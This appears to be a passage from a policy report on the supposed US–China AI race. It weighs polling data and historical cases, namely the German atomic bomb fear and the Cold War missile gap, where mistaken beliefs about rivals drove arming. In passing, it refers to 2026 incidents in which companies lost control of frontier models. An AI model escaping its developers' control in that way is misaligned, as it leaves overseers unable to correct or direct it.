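| Goddard | Americans, September 2026 | Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind? | Split |

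Respondents to the Fox News question could choose care without accepting that the United States might fall behind. The Politico question stated that risk explicitly, and support for slowing down was lower, although 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In an older poll, the conservative America's New Majority Project asked its question before and after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, but half still preferred limits.

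Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 American adults in which 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was. 18% thought the two were equal, and 33% were unsure. The belief that China is ahead is probably wrong for frontier models, since American companies have generally led by some months. Respondents may have been thinking of robots and factories, where China is stronger. Still, people who believe their country is behind are easy to persuade that it should catch up.

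Opinion seems friendlier to AI in China than in the United States. In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people who like AI products may still want their makers to slow down.

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The researchers were divided, with about 35% choosing a slower rate, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. The survey took place well before the events that led many company employees to call for pacing in 2026.

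A single survey question can prove little. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 52% of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but even more of them supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

Even a clear majority in a poll is weak evidence of what a government will do. In the early 1980s around 70% of Americans favoured a mutual freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan opposed it and carried 49 states in the 1984 election. Three years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, which nobody would have predicted from the freeze polls either. Voters choose between candidates rather than individual policies, and AI may not decide many votes. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

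Officials may also have different priorities from the public. A survey of the American national security community by the Institute for Security and Technology is titled *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, though it closed before the incidents of 2026 in which companies lost control of frontier models. The questions about China mostly offer a choice between slowing down alone and keeping up, but an assurance game depends on whether people would slow down if China did too.

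### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb, which started the American project, was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Germany still had excellent physicists and controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling Czech uranium.

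This letter led at first only to a committee with a tiny budget, though popular accounts often treat it as the start of the Manhattan Project. Historians give more weight to a 1941 British report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that October.

The German army had a uranium project, but early in 1942 it judged that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the physicist Werner Heisenberg and other scientists, and afterwards supported only modest research, mostly towards a reactor. The historian Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), attributes the decision not to pursue a bomb mainly to the army's review the previous winter, though some accounts say Hitler turned the bomb down.

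That same summer the US Army took over the American project. The United States spent about $2 billion on it, almost all after its supposed rival had dropped out. In the peak year the project used about 0.4% of the country's economic output.

British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. An American mission called Alsos found it that November in Strasbourg, in the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The papers showed that the Germans had not yet got a reactor working, which Enrico Fermi's team had done in Chicago two years earlier.

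Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project because Germany had no bomb. He was a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, and towards the end of 1944 he heard that the Germans had given up trying to build one. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain in December. Officials told him not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so he told his colleagues he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He was in fact worried about her, and that may have made leaving easier.

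In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why others had stayed on the Manhattan Project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Szilard stayed too, but in July 1945 he and 69 others signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender.

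The mistaken belief therefore explains the project's start much better than its continuation. By late 1944 the project had factories, a large staff and another enemy. Rotblat also remembered Groves saying that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Correcting a mistaken belief about a rival can come too late to stop a race that an earlier correction may have prevented.

Without the fear of Germany, the bomb might have been built several years later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, though nobody can know. The American project also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, correctly inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

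### The missile gap

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) on 21 August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik six weeks later. In November a committee of experts warned President Dwight Eisenhower that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to use ICBMs to attack American bombers on the ground. Over the next four years, American intelligence agencies repeatedly cut their estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have.

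| Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| Estimate of December 1957 | 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| Estimate of February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50 to 100 in mid-1961, with sharp disagreement between agencies |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time |
| Actual force in September 1961 | 4 at one base, Plesetsk, not counting test pads |

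The United States had about forty ICBMs by then, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who had worked on the danger of a Soviet surprise attack, later wrote that the secret estimate of 1961 put the Soviet total at exactly four missiles. The declassified September estimate gives 10 to 25, so he may have been remembering the number that satellites had found.

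The analysts went wrong mainly by assuming that Moscow would build as many missiles as they estimated its factories could make. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. In fact, its first ICBM was enormous, expensive and slow to prepare for launch, so he deployed only a few and waited for a better design. He stayed in the arms race in the meantime by building hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe.

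John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the United States kept building missiles and had 1,054 ICBMs by 1967. That year McNamara said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Partly in response to the American build-up, the Soviet Union expanded its own force during the 1960s, and by about 1970 it did have more ICBMs than the United States.

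The mistaken belief in a missile gap probably affected how many missiles the United States built, and how fast, more than whether it built them. Eisenhower had already given ICBMs the highest priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The historian Christopher Preble, in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), shows that the charge of a gap also appealed to people who wanted more military spending for economic reasons, so its support did not come only from error.

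*Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, by Haydn Belfield and a co-author, uses such cases to warn against what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up that does not suit a state's real situation. But these examples do not show how often fear is mistaken, because governments have also underestimated their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

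In the case of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Western governments were too trusting and some Soviet officials were too suspicious. More suspicion would have helped the West but worsened the Soviet error. Inspection could have corrected both errors, just as satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap.

### Whether China is in the same race

Many American leaders describe AI as a race with China. *Against racing to AGI* notes that Altman and Amodei have both argued that democracies must develop AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify as AGI gets closer.

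Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he points out that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

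In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, support this with evidence about Chinese policy. They say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders have not made AGI a national target. The government's main AI programme instead promotes using AI throughout the economy.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that this programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a state project on that scale would need. The article is not independent confirmation, because it draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

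It also describes how American companies have used the idea of a race. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. The article cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

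However, a claim can be true even if people profit from it, and the case against the race has weaknesses. Published plans are poor evidence about secret programmes, as the Soviet biologists showed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A Chinese company that competes only for customers may also build a model as powerful as one from a national crash programme, and by 2026 Chinese companies were close enough to the frontier to worry American ones. So there is little public evidence that Beijing was racing for AGI in 2025, but good evidence that Chinese companies were competing to build advanced models.

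The distinction affects what a government can do. If the fastest race is between American companies, Congress can slow it by law without China's agreement, at least until Chinese competitors catch up. If Beijing has its own crash programme, a domestic law would gain much less time.

American conduct does not fit an all-out race either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But it warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Some anecdotal evidence supports this warning. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan made it very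 hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

The belief could also provoke hostile action, which would be worse than a faster race. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. This could happen even if the companies were not close to AGI, as long as Chinese leaders believed they were.
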